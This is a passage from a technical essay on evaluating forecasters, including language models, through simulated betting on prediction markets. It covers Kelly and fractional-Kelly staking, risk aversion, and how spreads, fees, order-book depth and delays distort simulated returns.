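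That recalculation takes so little computation that it can be routine. If one forecaster has the higher certainty equivalent at γ = 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, the evaluator's choice of γ within that range hardly matters. If the order changes, as it does for 0.45 and 0.9, the crossing point shows how much risk a user would have to tolerate before preferring the bolder forecaster. If a benchmark must publish a single number, γ = 1 for both stakes and results is the easiest choice to defend, with published limits on extreme forecasts.

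## Fractional stakes and compounding

In the simulations described so far, every market has its own budget, so a loss in one market doesn't affect the stake in the next. A simulation can instead start with a single bankroll and stake a share of it each time, so that gains and losses compound. The Kelly stake is the usual starting point because it maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. But bettors and researchers often stake only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount, such as half, mainly because forecasts contain errors and staking far too much does more damage than staking far too little.

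### The growth curve

Suppose a bettor faces the same bet again and again. Yes costs 50 cents, the true probability is 0.6, and the bettor stakes a share f of the bankroll. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After S wins and F losses, as *Portfolio Optimization for Binary Options Based on Relative Entropy* sets out, the bankroll has changed by a factor of (1 + f)^S × (1 − f)^F. The expected logarithm of growth per bet is therefore

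g(f) = 0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f).

The slope of expected log growth is 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), which is zero at f = 0.2, the Kelly stake. The table shows what happens to $100 over 100 bets. The median column is for 60 wins.

| Stake | Multiple of Kelly | Log growth per bet | Median wealth | Mean wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.0150 | $450 | $724 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.0201 | $749 | $5,050 |
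| 30% | 1.5 | 0.0147 | $437 | $33,930 |
| 40% | 2 | −0.0024 | $78 | $219,976 |
| 60% | 3 | −0.0845 | 2 cents | $8.35 million |

Growth falls to zero at a stake of 38.9% of the bankroll, just under twice the Kelly stake. At larger stakes, the bankroll shrinks in a typical run even if the bettor's probabilities are all correct.

For small edges at even odds, *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) approximates the growth rate as 2aδ − a²/2, where a is the stake and 0.5 + δ is the true probability. This parabola peaks at the Kelly stake, 2δ, and returns to zero at twice that. A bettor who stakes a fraction λ of Kelly gets λ(2 − λ) of the maximum growth, so half Kelly keeps three quarters of the growth while halving the swings. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) uses a bet with a 52% chance of winning,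 where the Kelly stake is 4%. Staking two thirds of that amount reduces growth by about a ninth.

Near the Kelly stake, underbetting and overbetting by the same amount reduce growth almost equally. In the table, staking 10 points too little lowers growth per bet by 0.0051, and staking 10 points too much lowers it by 0.0054. The difference grows with larger errors. At worst, underbetting produces no growth, whereas tripling the Kelly stake typically leaves 2 cents of the original $100.

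### How forecast errors lead to overbetting

A forecaster can be right on average and still bet too much. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 and the price is 50 cents, but the forecaster says 0.5 half the time and 0.7 the other half. The Kelly stakes are then 0% and 40% of the bankroll, which average to the correct 20%. But growth is zero with the first stake and slightly negative with the second, so the forecaster makes no money in the long run. With half Kelly, the stakes are 0% and 20%, and the average growth is 0.0101 per bet.

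Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, study this problem in general. They hold the true probability fixed, let the forecaster's estimate vary around it, and look for the fraction of the Kelly stake with the highest average utility. According to Morse, in *Fractional Kelly*, they prove that full Kelly is never the best choice in this model, provided the bettor can take either side. *Never Go Full Kelly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives their rule of thumb:

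λ = (p − q)² / ((p − q)² + σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. In the example above, the edge and the error are both 0.1, so the rule gives one half. Morse recalculated a case from the paper with a true probability of 0.7 at even odds. The best fraction was about half for an error of 0.2 and nearly one for an error of 0.05, and the rule gives 0.5 and 0.94.

Baker and McHale also report that shrunken stakes did better than full Kelly in simulations and on tennis betting data. In *Modified Kelly Criteria*, Chu, Wu and Swartz (2018) found that the right amount of shrinkage can differ markedly depending on how the bettor penalises errors, although the stakes were smaller than full Kelly in every case they studied.

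A commenter on *Never Go Full Kelly* objects that a forecast of 0.6 already takes the forecaster's uncertainty into account, so someone with logarithmic utility and well-calibrated forecasts should stake the full Kelly amount. The post's author replied with two integrals that show how this argument differs from Baker and McHale's. Baker and McHale fix the true probability and let the estimate vary, as in the example where the forecaster says 0.5 or 0.7 when the true probability is 0.6. The commenter does the reverse. If the forecaster says 0.6 and the true probability is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, Yes wins 60% of the time and the best stake is the full Kelly amount, 20%.

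The commenter's argument is sound, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify a smaller stake. A smaller stake is justified if the forecaster makes errors and hasn't corrected for them, which a researcher can check. The researcher has to check calibration among markets at similar prices, because good calibration overall isn't enough. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated if half of the events happen. But if an event is correctly priced at 80 cents, this forecaster's Kelly bet puts 37.5% of the bankroll on No. A long series of such bets would typically shrink the bankroll by about 18% per bet.

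### Full Kelly on a blended forecast

Staking a fraction of Kelly is equivalent to changing the forecast. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show this with one line of algebra:

λ(p − q)/(1 − q) = (p′ − q)/(1 − q), where p′ = λp + (1 − λ)q.

The right-hand side is the full Kelly stake for the blended forecast p′. In the Macron market, with a forecast of 0.55 and a price of 40 cents, a half-Kelly bettor stakes 12.5% of the bankroll. A full-Kelly bettor with a forecast of 0.475 would stake the same amount.

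With full Kelly staking, the logarithm of the ratio of the final bankroll to the starting bankroll equals the forecaster's total log score minus the market's. With fractional Kelly, the same holds for a blend of the forecast and the market price. A half-Kelly simulation therefore scores the average of the two instead of the original forecast.

This can change a ranking. The table again uses the forecasts of 0.45 and 0.9, with a true probability of 0.6 and a price of 50 cents.

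| λ | 0.45 after blending | Log growth | 0.9 after blending | Log growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.0251 | 0.90 | −0.2911 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | −0.0113 | 0.70 | −0.0024 |
| 0.25 | 0.4875 | −0.0053 | 0.60 | +0.0201 |

At full Kelly, the forecast of 0.9 does far worse than the more accurate forecast, but at half Kelly it does better. At quarter Kelly, the blend happens to equal the true probability, so the forecast of 0.9 produces the highest possible growth despite being less accurate.

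For the same reason, fractional Kelly gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate. If the market price is 0.5, a forecaster who believes 0.6 and knows that the simulation uses half Kelly does best to report 0.7, and under quarter Kelly, 0.9. Log growth under fractional Kelly is therefore an improper score of the original forecast, though it is a proper score of the forecast blended with the market price.

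Bettors often do well to blend their own beliefs with the market's. Beygelzimer and colleagues give this a Bayesian interpretation in which the bettor's belief rests on t observations, the market's rests on t′ separate observations, and the right weight on the bettor's belief is t/(t + t′). They also mention an online contest, ProbabilitySports, in which the simple average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. *Never Go Full Kelly* derives a similar weight from the sizes of the bettor's and the market's errors. If the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the weight is one half.

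But a weighted average isn't always the right way to combine two opinions. The post gives the example of a murder suspect, Bob. One person has found a bloody sock and thinks there is a 40% chance that Bob did it. Another has overheard a conversation and thinks the chance is 20%. Someone who knows about both clues might reasonably go above 40%, but no average of 20% and 40% can be that high.

Fractional staking also risks shrinking the same forecast twice. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) points out that half Kelly on a raw estimate can be the same decision as full Kelly on an estimate already corrected for error. A language model that sees the price may already have made this correction. In the *ForecastGym* tests, Gemini's disagreement with the price fell by about half once it saw the price, so a half-Kelly stake would have reflected roughly a quarter of the original disagreement.

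### Why λ is not 1/γ

CRRA stakes also shrink as the bettor becomes more cautious, and people often treat half Kelly as the choice of a bettor with γ = 2. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, notes that the match is exact for investments with lognormal returns and approximate for others. The returns on a contract that pays either $1 or nothing are far from lognormal.

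The difference lies in what each rule blends. Fractional Kelly averages the probabilities, whereas CRRA staking in effect averages the logarithms of the odds, with a weight of 1/γ on the forecast. These are the resulting shares of the bankroll at risk:

| Price of Yes | Forecast | Half Kelly | CRRA, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 0.55 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 40 cents | 0.55 | 12.5% | 12.4% |
| 10 cents | 0.50 | 22.2% | 16.7% |
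| 50 cents | 0.90 | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| 50 cents | 1.00 | 50.0% | 100.0% |

Half Kelly (λ = 0.5) and CRRA utility with γ = 2 give nearly the same stake when the forecast is close to the price. When the forecast is further from the price, either rule can stake more than the other. They differ most for a forecast of 1, where half Kelly stakes half the bankroll but a CRRA bettor stakes all of it at any γ, because the forecast odds are infinite. Labelling a λ = 0.5 benchmark "γ = 2" therefore misdescribes how it stakes on its boldest forecasts, which affect the ranking most.

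### Mean wealth and median wealth

In the growth-curve table, mean wealth keeps rising with the stake, even when the typical bettor loses nearly everything. At three times the Kelly stake, the mean is $8.35 million and the median is 2 cents. The mean comes almost entirely from very rare runs with far more than 60 wins.

Ziemba reports a simulation that shows the same effect with better odds. A bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each of which returns $1.14 per dollar on average. The chance of winning a bet ranges from 19% to 57%. These are the results of 1,000 runs:

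| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Mean final wealth | $48,135 | $13,069 |
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Lowest | $18 | $145 |
| Highest | $483,883 | $111,770 |
| Runs that finished ahead | 870 | 954 |
| Runs that grew more than 100-fold | 166 | 1 |

The worst full-Kelly run lost 98% of the bankroll despite a 14% advantage on every bet. Ziemba also reports a larger set of 2,000 runs, in which the mean for full Kelly was $524,195. The best of these runs reached almost $319 million and accounts for 30% of that mean.

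A benchmark usually has only one history to bet on, so its final bankroll is a single draw from a distribution like this one. Compounding also makes modest differences in forecasting look large. In the growth-curve table, $749 and $450 correspond to growth rates of 0.0201 and 0.0150 per bet. Average log growth per bet is easier to compare between forecasters, especially when they bet on different numbers of markets.

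One data error can create a simulated profit. *Not feeling the buzz* (2023) re-examined a published tennis study in which the stakes varied with the size of the apparent mispricing. The dataset contained one bet with erroneous odds, and without it the two most profitable models both lost money. According to the correction, the same error would have raised returns much less with flat £1 stakes.

### Samuelson and the Kelly school

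Different stakes maximise mean and median wealth, so a bettor has to decide which matters. Supporters of the Kelly stake argue that, given enough bets, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than anyone using an essentially different strategy. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011), the economist Paul Samuelson argued that this doesn't make it the best strategy for everyone, because maximising expected log wealth need not even approximately maximise expected utility for people with other utility functions, however long the sequence of bets.

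In the repeated bet at 50 cents, for example, a bettor with γ = 0.5 wants to stake 38.5% each time, nearly twice the Kelly stake. A Kelly bettor has about an 82% chance of being ahead of this bettor after 100 bets, and that chance approaches certainty as the bets continue. But when the aggressive bettor is ahead, the lead is often very large. Starting from $100, someone with γ = 0.5 values 100 aggressive bets as much as a certain $5,050 and 100 Kelly bets as much as a certain $1,979, and this gap widens with more bets.

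Ziemba, who worked on Kelly betting for decades, accepts that log betting maximises only log utility and that no number of favourable bets rules out a large loss, as his own simulation shows. He defends Kelly betting on practical grounds, arguing that investors who want long-run growth can do very well with Kelly stakes, and that half Kelly gives more security to those who need it. In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson seemed to suggest that half Kelly or a utility of −1/w, which is CRRA utility at γ = 2, explained the data better.

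Other defenders try to separate the long-run claim from utility. Harry Markowitz, whom Ziemba quotes, says it is reasonable to call a portfolio better "in the long run" if its wealth eventually overtakes another's and stays ahead forever, but adds that this doesn't oblige an investor with a finite life to choose it. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Peters (2011) argues that the logarithm doesn't have to describe anyone's taste for risk. When gains multiply, average log growth is the rate at which one person's wealth grows over time, whereas mean wealth is an average across many hypothetical copies of that person.

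Neither argument establishes how long the long run is. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that log betting can come close to dominating after a moderate number of bets when risk is low, but can need very many when risk is high.

The dispute matters more to investors than to people who score forecasts. Ranking forecasts by full-Kelly bankroll gives the same order as ranking them by log score, which is a proper score regardless of anyone's attitude to risk.

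### Problems in running the simulation

With a single bankroll, one wrong forecast of 0 or 1 ends a full-Kelly simulation because nothing remains for later bets. A forecast of 0.99 is nearly as dangerous. At a price of 50 cents, the bettor stakes 98% of the bankroll and, if the bet loses, would typically need about 194 of the 60% bets described above to recover. Half Kelly loses at most half of the bankroll on one bet, so it hides this weakness in a forecaster.

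The Kelly formula also assumes that one bet settles before the next begins, but on a real exchange many markets are open at once. Suppose contracts in ten independent markets each cost 50 cents and each have a forecast probability of 0.6. The formula stakes 20% of the bankroll on each, or 200% in total. The stakes that maximise expected log wealth across all ten are just under 10% each. *Issues Related to Sports Gambling* (Insley, Mok and Swartz) gives an algorithm for finding such stakes when the odds differ.

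A simulation can avoid spending more than it has by handling the ten markets one after another and staking 20% of the remaining cash on each. But starting from $100, it stakes $20 on the first market and $2.68 on the tenth, so how much each forecast counts depends on the processing order, which may be arbitrary, such as alphabetical order.

When markets are related, stakes that are sensible individually can be too large in total. Take two markets that always resolve the same way, such as whether a candidate will win an election and whether the same candidate will take office. At a price of 50 cents and a forecast of 0.6, full Kelly stakes 20% of the bankroll on each. The bettor has then put 40% on a single event, twice the Kelly stake, and can expect no long-run growth even if the forecast is exactly right. Half Kelly reaches the same total with four such markets, at 10% each.

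When contracts must be bought whole, a small bankroll can't place some of the stakes that a Kelly rule prescribes. Suppose Yes costs 90 cents, the forecast is 0.905 and the bankroll is $20. Half Kelly stakes 2.5%, or 50 cents, which doesn't buy a single contract. Rounding down therefore removes bets on small disagreements between forecast and price, and it removes more of them when contracts are expensive or the bankroll has shrunk. Ziemba notes that rounding down at least keeps a Kelly bettor from losing the last unit of money, though the betting stops there. If money could be divided indefinitely, a bettor who never staked everything would never reach zero, so researchers who report "ruin" have to choose a threshold for it.

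### Choosing the fraction

A researcher who picks λ after seeing the results can report a profit even if the forecaster has no skill. Suppose a forecaster says 0.6 in 100 markets that are correctly priced at 50 cents, and by luck 55 of the events happen. Full Kelly turns $100 into $99, but half Kelly turns it into $165. If only 45 events had happened, the best λ would have been zero, and the researcher would have reported no loss.

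Beggy (2023), a student paper on sports betting, recommends λ = 0.5 and a 10% threshold for placing a bet, after finding that full Kelly went bankrupt in every scenario. It reports an annual return of about 80% over 11 years with these settings, but measured that return on the same matches used to choose them. Allerød and Bargisen (2025), in *Machine Learning in Football Betting*, took more precautions, including a final test on separate matches. Without filters, their Kelly and portfolio strategies lost money on the betting exchange Betfair. Their best filtered strategy grew by 3.71% a year over the whole period. This lower figure is much more credible, although tuning may not explain the whole difference because the two projects used different data.

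Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues (2021) made the most thorough comparison of staking rules in *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice*. Using model forecasts, they tested ten staking strategies on horse racing, then dropped two informal ones and tested the other eight on basketball and football. They chose λ and the other settings on one part of the data, picking the settings with the highest median final wealth among those that kept the 5th percentile above 90% of the starting bankroll. They then ran each strategy through the rest of the data 1,000 times, shuffling the order of the games and leaving out a random 10% each time. They counted a run as ruined if the bankroll ever fell below 0.01% of its starting value.

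Wealth in the table is a multiple of the starting bankroll:

| | Horse racing | Basketball | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races or games in the dataset | 2,700 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| Model's log-score gap to the odds | +0.0022 | −0.0146 | −0.013 |
| Full Kelly, median wealth | 4.11 | 0.000009 | 0.000000002 |
| Full Kelly, runs ruined | 0.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Fractional Kelly, median wealth | 3.39 | 2.40 | 10.05 |
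| Fractional Kelly, mean wealth | 14.2 | 2.7 | 11.8 |
| Fractional Kelly, runs ruined | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Full Kelly made money only in horse racing, the one sport where the model had a better log score than the odds, as expected from the link between log wealth and log score. Fractional Kelly made money in all three sports. In basketball and football, the model was less accurate than the bookmaker, but a blend of the two forecasts was evidently good enough to overcome margins of 3% to 4%. This fits Hubáček and Šír's argument that a less accurate model can be profitable if its errors differ from the market's.

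The same forecasts therefore led to certain ruin or a tenfold gain depending on λ. Uhrín and colleagues conclude that a worse model can easily beat a better one if its staking strategy is better. This is useful advice for bettors, but it also means that the staking rule can matter more than the forecasts in a benchmark.

The 1,000 runs barely measure the effect of luck in the game results, because every run uses mostly the same games. In horse racing, the simulation bets on one race at a time, so the order of the races doesn't affect the final bankroll, and the runs differ only in which tenth of the races is missing. Yet mean wealth under full Kelly is 15.6 and median wealth is 4.11, so a small number of races must account for much of the profit. Because the runs overlap so much, the absence of ruined runs under fractional Kelly is also weak evidence that ruin was unlikely.

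They also tested a robust version of Kelly, which assumes that the true probabilities are the least favourable within a certain range of the forecast. It had the lowest median of the risk-controlled Kelly strategies in every sport, but also the smallest losses along the way. *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (2017) found that a robust method gave the highest returns of the methods tested, while staking much less than standard Kelly. How much caution reduces returns evidently depends on how wrong the forecasts are.

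Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest a way to set λ without seeing the outcomes first. The bettor keeps half the money in cash and uses the other half for full Kelly bets, never moving money between the two. If the bettor starts with $100 in the Macron market, a win raises the betting money from $50 to $68.75, so λ, its share of the total, rises from 0.5 to 0.58. A loss lowers λ to 0.43. The bettor can never lose more than half the original bankroll, and forecasters still rank by their total log scores.

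This method would have left a bettor with only the cash half in Uhrín and colleagues' basketball and football tests, because full Kelly lost practically everything, although a fixed fraction made money. To guard against such losses, a bettor can divide the bankroll equally among five accounts with λ fixed at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The final total is then always at least a fifth of what the whole bankroll would have become under the best of the five fractions.

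## Spreads, fees and limited depth

The staking rules so far assume that a bettor can buy any number of contracts at a single price q. On a real exchange, a buyer has to accept offers from other traders, each at its own price and for a limited number of contracts, and usually pays a fee. A simulation that leaves out these costs can show a profit on trades that would have lost money.

### Three prices for one contract

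Kalshi and Polymarket run an order book for each market, which is a list of unfilled orders. A limit order specifies a side, a price and a size, and waits until someone accepts it. A market order trades immediately against the best waiting orders. If several orders wait at the same price, the oldest trades first. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) describes this rule for Polymarket. People who post waiting orders are called makers, and people who accept them takers.

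Here is an invented order book for Yes contracts in the Macron market:

| Waiting orders | Price | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to sell | 50 cents | 600 |
| | 45 cents | 250 |
| | 43 cents | 100 |
| | 42 cents | 50 |
| Offers to buy | 38 cents | 80 |
| | 37 cents | 150 |

Buying a Yes contract immediately costs 42 cents. Buying a No contract immediately means taking the other side of the 38-cent offer to buy Yes, which costs 62 cents. The spread is 4 cents, so one Yes and one No contract together cost $1.04. The midpoint is 40 cents, but nobody is offering to trade at that price. The last traded price could be 42 cents, 38 cents or an older figure.

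The spread can't be smaller than the exchange's minimum price step, called a tick. A one-cent tick is large relative to the price of a cheap contract. If the highest bid is 2 cents and the lowest ask is 3 cents, a buyer pays 20% more than the midpoint. Polymarket's *Changelog* records a switch to quarter-cent ticks for World Cup markets in July 2026, to allow tighter spreads.

A simulation that buys at the last traded price can show a profit for a forecaster who knows no more than the market. Suppose the true probability is always 40%, the quotes stay at 38 and 42 cents, and the last trade is equally likely to have been at either price. The forecaster always says 0.40. After a trade at 38 cents, the simulation buys Yes at 38, and after a trade at 42 cents, it buys No at 58. Each purchase appears to earn 2 cents on average. At the quoted prices, however, Yes costs 42 cents and No costs 62,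 so each purchase would actually lose 2 cents on average.

Buying at the midpoint removes this error but still leaves out half the spread. If the true probability is sometimes 39% and sometimes 41%, a forecaster who always knows which earns 1 cent per contract at the midpoint. The same purchases lose 1 cent each at the prices on offer. Rescaling the Yes and No prices to add up to $1 has the same drawback, because the rescaled price is a reasonable estimate of the market's probability but not a price at which anyone can buy.

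### The range where no bet is worth making

Let a be the price of Yes and b the price of No. If the forecast probability is p, the expected profit is p − a on a Yes contract and (1 − p) − b on a No contract. Buying Yes is worthwhile only if p is above a, and buying No only if p is below 1 − b. The bettor should do nothing if p is between 1 − b and a. In the order book above, this range is 0.38 to 0.42.

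Gu and colleagues account for the spread in their proper bet by measuring the forecast's disagreement with the market from the bid or ask price, whichever is nearer the forecast. Jose and colleagues do the same for a risk-averse bettor. If the bid is 0.38 and the ask is 0.42, a forecast of 0.55 leads to a purchase of 2 × (0.55 − 0.42) = 0.26 of a Yes contract, compared with 0.30 at the midpoint. If the true probability is 0.45, the 4-cent spread reduces the expected profit by almost half, from 1.5 cents to 0.78 cents.

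Their profit decomposition still holds, but the purchase price replaces the midpoint as the market's forecast. A profit is therefore guaranteed only to a forecaster who is more accurate than the price paid. If the forecast is 0.43 and the true probability is 0.418, the forecast is off by 1.2 percentage points and the midpoint of 0.40 is off by 1.8, but buying Yes at 42 cents loses 0.2 cents on average. A forecaster who is more accurate than the midpoint can't lose on average in a single yes-or-no market without trading costs, but a spread makes this possible whenever the forecast lies outside the no-bet range by less than half the spread.

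### Being forced to spend the budget

The CRRA rule described earlier requires the bettor to spend the whole dollar on Yes or No contracts. This is harmless when the two prices add up to $1, because a matched pair of one Yes and one No contract then costs $1 and pays $1. With a spread, each matched pair costs more than the $1 it pays, so it loses money.

Suppose Yes and No each cost 52 cents, and a bettor with logarithmic utility gives the event a 50% chance. The rule spends 50 cents of the bettor's dollar on each side, buying 0.9615 of each contract. Only one side pays out, so the bettor ends up with 96.15 cents whatever happens, a loss of about 3.8%. A bettor who could hold cash would avoid this loss by not betting.

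The requirement can also make a good forecast look worthless. If a forecast of 0.6 is correct, the forced bettor ends up with $1.15 if the event happens and 77 cents if it doesn't, which is worth 98.1 cents to someone with logarithmic utility. A bettor allowed to hold cash would stake 16.7 cents on Yes and keep the rest, ending up with $1.15 if the event happens and 83 cents if it doesn't, which is worth 101.3 cents. At these prices, forced bets beat holding the dollar only when a correct forecast is above about 0.64 or below about 0.36, whereas a bettor who can hold cash gains from any correct forecast above 0.52 or below 0.48.

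Forced spending doesn't change the ranking within a market. Spending $1 at prices that total $1.04 buys the same contracts as spending 96.15 cents at prices that total $1, so every forecaster's payout shrinks by the same 3.8% at every γ. It does lower the average payout expected without skill. Prophet Arena's standard rule also spends a full dollar in every market, so a model that bought at these prices and picked sides at random would average about 0.96, not 1. An average payout of 0.98 would then be some evidence of forecasting skill, even though a trader would lose money.

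### Fees

Both exchanges use a fee that is highest at 50 cents and falls towards zero at either extreme. In a schedule filed with the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Kalshi sets the fee for buying C contracts at price P at

0.07 × C × P × (1 − P),

rounded up to the next cent, with nothing to pay at settlement. This gives $1.75 for 100 contracts at 50 cents, the same amount that 0xinsider reports from Kalshi's schedule of February 5, 2026. Kalshi's *Fees* page adds that some markets have different fees and that some also charge makers. Where makers do pay, InGame gives the same formula with a rate of 0.0175, a quarter of the taker's rate. According to Oddpool, markets on the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 stock indexes charge half the usual fee.

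Polymarket uses the same formula, charges only takers, and sets a different rate for each category. The rate is 0.05 for sports, finance, technology and elections, and 0.01 for economics, weather, culture and most other politics. Geopolitics markets have no fee. The table shows what a taker pays before rounding. The edge is how far the true probability must exceed the purchase price for the bet to break even.

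| | Rate | Share of stake at 5 cents | At 50 cents | At 95 cents | Edge needed at 5 or 95 cents | Edge needed at 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, standard | 0.07 | 6.65% | 3.5% | 0.35% | 0.33 points | 1.75 points |
| Polymarket, higher rate | 0.05 | 4.75% | 2.5% | 0.25% | 0.24 points | 1.25 points |
| Polymarket, lower rate | 0.01 | 0.95% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.05 points | 0.25 points |

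Contracts at 5 and 95 cents carry the same fee, but a dollar buys 19 times as many contracts at 5 cents. Fees therefore matter most for longshots in a simulation that stakes one dollar per market, and for evenly balanced markets in one that buys one contract per market.

In the Macron order book, Kalshi's fee adds 1.7 cents to the cost of Yes and 1.6 cents to the cost of No, which widens the no-bet range from 0.38–0.42 to about 0.36–0.44. A trader who sells before the event resolves pays the fee a second time and loses another half of the spread.

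Rounding matters for very small bets. Kalshi's *Fee Rounding* explains that users who aren't direct members of the exchange have balances in whole cents. The fee on one contract at 5 cents is a third of a cent before rounding, but the buyer pays 6 cents in total, so the fee is effectively 20% of the stake. On an order of 100 contracts, it is 6.8%. Anyone simulating one-contract bets therefore has to choose between copying the exchange's rounding and treating each contract as part of a larger order.

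Flat fees take a much larger share of the stake on longshots. Kalshi once charged makers 0.25 cents per contract, which was a quarter of the stake on a 1-cent contract, as InGame points out. The one-cent allowance for fees and slippage in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* is also flat, so it adds 2% to the price of a 50-cent contract and 20% to the price of a 5-cent one.

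Fees also change over time. Oddpool reports that Polymarket charged nothing for most of its history, introduced fees on 15-minute cryptocurrency markets in early 2026, and extended them to most categories on March 30. The fee for buying 100 weather contracts at 50 cents each was $1.25 until November 20, 2026, according to an earlier version of Polymarket's fee page, and is now 25 cents. To reconstruct what a trader would have earned, a researcher needs the fee in force on the day of each bet.

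### Buying more than the best offer

A large order uses up the best offers and moves on to worse ones. In the Macron order book, the first 50 Yes contracts cost 42 cents each, the next 100 cost 43, and so on. The table shows a buyer's results, excluding fees, when the true probability is 48%.

| Contracts bought | Price of the last one | Average price | Expected profit | Return on stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
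| 10 | 42 cents | 42.0 cents | $0.60 | 14.3% |
| 100 | 43 cents | 42.5 cents | $5.50 | 12.9% |
| 400 | 45 cents | 44.1 cents | $15.50 | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 50 cents | 47.7 cents | $3.50 | 0.7% |

The most profitable purchase is 400 contracts, because the remaining 600 cost 50 cents each and are worth only 48. A simulation that multiplied the profit on ten contracts by 100 would give $60 for the largest order instead of $3.50. The $56.50 difference is the liquidity loss from the profit decomposition, and Gu and colleagues note that anyone with a copy of the order book can calculate it directly.

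A snapshot of the order book can overstate the cost for a patient trader. After a purchase, other people may post new offers at 42 cents, so buying in small pieces over several hours can be cheaper than buying 1,000 contracts at once. But they may instead notice the purchases and raise their prices. A historical order book can't show which would have happened, because the simulated trader never bought anything in that market.

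The same problem arises with limit orders. A forecaster could avoid paying the spread by offering to buy Yes at 39 cents, but the order is filled only if someone sells at that price. Sellers are especially likely to accept when news has just made Yes less valuable. A simulation that assumes every such order is filled will therefore include too many good purchases. In Gu and colleagues' live test on Kalshi, only 236 of the agent's 396 orders were filled.

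Price impact matters more in some markets than in others. In July 2026 the vendor River Markets found that an order for 50,000 contracts on Kalshi would raise the average price by only 0.11 cents. The taker's fee was $598, or 1.2 cents per contract, about eleven times the price impact. River Markets describes Kalshi's sports and economics markets as the deepest in its comparison, so the result is a poor guide to the thousands of smaller markets that a benchmark may include.

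### Delay and tied-up money

Prices can become outdated within minutes. While a language model spends ten minutes researching a news story, other traders may read the same story and push the price of Yes from 40 to 55 cents. Recording the price when the forecast is ready removes most of the error, though an order still takes time to reach the exchange.

Depth can also shrink when a trader most wants it. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) cites research on Polymarket's markets on whether Bitcoin will rise or fall over five minutes, which found that makers sharply reduce their offers if the result is still in doubt near the end. A simulation that assumed normal depth in the last minute would include trades that few people could have made.

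The trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* skips markets with little money on offer, rejects orders based on outdated market data, and cancels any order that can't trade in full immediately. In its archive, 44 of 59 decisions to open a position passed filters for liquidity, unclear resolution rules and overlap with other bets. A benchmark that bets on every forecast would have included the other 15.

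A further cost is that the money for a bet stays locked up until the event resolves, unless the trader sells early. *Beyond Forecasting* handles this by ranking possible bets by their expected return per month,

(p/q − 1) × 30/T,

where T is the number of days until the event resolves, with a minimum of one. A forecast of 0.55 at a price of 50 cents, with ten days to go, has an expected return of 10%, or 30% per month. A forecast of 0.60 at 40 cents, with 300 days to go, has an expected return of 50%, or only 5% per month. The agent would choose the first bet, even though the second forecast differs from the price by four times as much.

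The agent drops bets below a minimum monthly return. This is sensible for a trader with limited money, who can use the same dollar again if a bet settles in ten days. But it penalizes long-range forecasters when returns are used to measure forecasting, because a correct forecast about next year may never lead to a bet.

Ignoring the delay causes the opposite error. If an event is certain to happen in a year and money earns 4% elsewhere, a trader who earns no interest on the contract will pay at most about 96 cents for it. A model that forecasts 0.99 will then buy at 96 cents and appear to make a 4% profit by forecasting, but that profit is only a year's interest. The effect should be smaller on Kalshi, which pays interest on a user's whole balance, including money in open positions (whirligigbear, *A quick survey of prediction market fees*).

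### Who makes money on real exchanges

*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) examined 600 Polymarket markets and found wider spreads on longshots. It also found that waiting orders were distributed across many prices instead of concentrated at the best one. A simulation that uses midpoints therefore overstates returns more for a forecaster who often buys longshots than for one who sticks to evenly balanced markets. It is also hard to work out what buyers paid. In the same study, trade directions (purchase or sale) inferred from Polymarket's public data feed matched the blockchain record only about 59% of the time, barely better than chance.

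Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, used 41.6 million Kalshi trades to study what makers lose to better-informed traders. Informed trades moved prices more in "single-name" markets than in broad-based ones. Spreads were only modestly wider in the single-name markets, yet makers earned twice as much per contract there. Bartlett attributes this to traders betting too much on Yes in markets that mostly resolve No, which gives makers enough profit to cover their losses to informed traders. A model that merely leaned towards No in those markets would share some of this profit, provided the spread and fees didn't exceed its gains.

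*Who Aggregates Information?* examined about one day of trading in the five-minute Bitcoin markets, covering 738,393 trades and 15,134 accounts. Makers gained $45,300 and retail traders lost $66,700. The most persistent makers received 91.4% of their profit when the markets resolved and less than 9% from buying and selling beforehand. A maker who buys both sides at 48 cents in a series of fair coin flips would also receive the profit at settlement, so this timing doesn't prove that makers know the outcome. The paper cites stronger evidence from Polymarket as a whole, where the accounts that made money tended to post limit orders on the side that eventually won.

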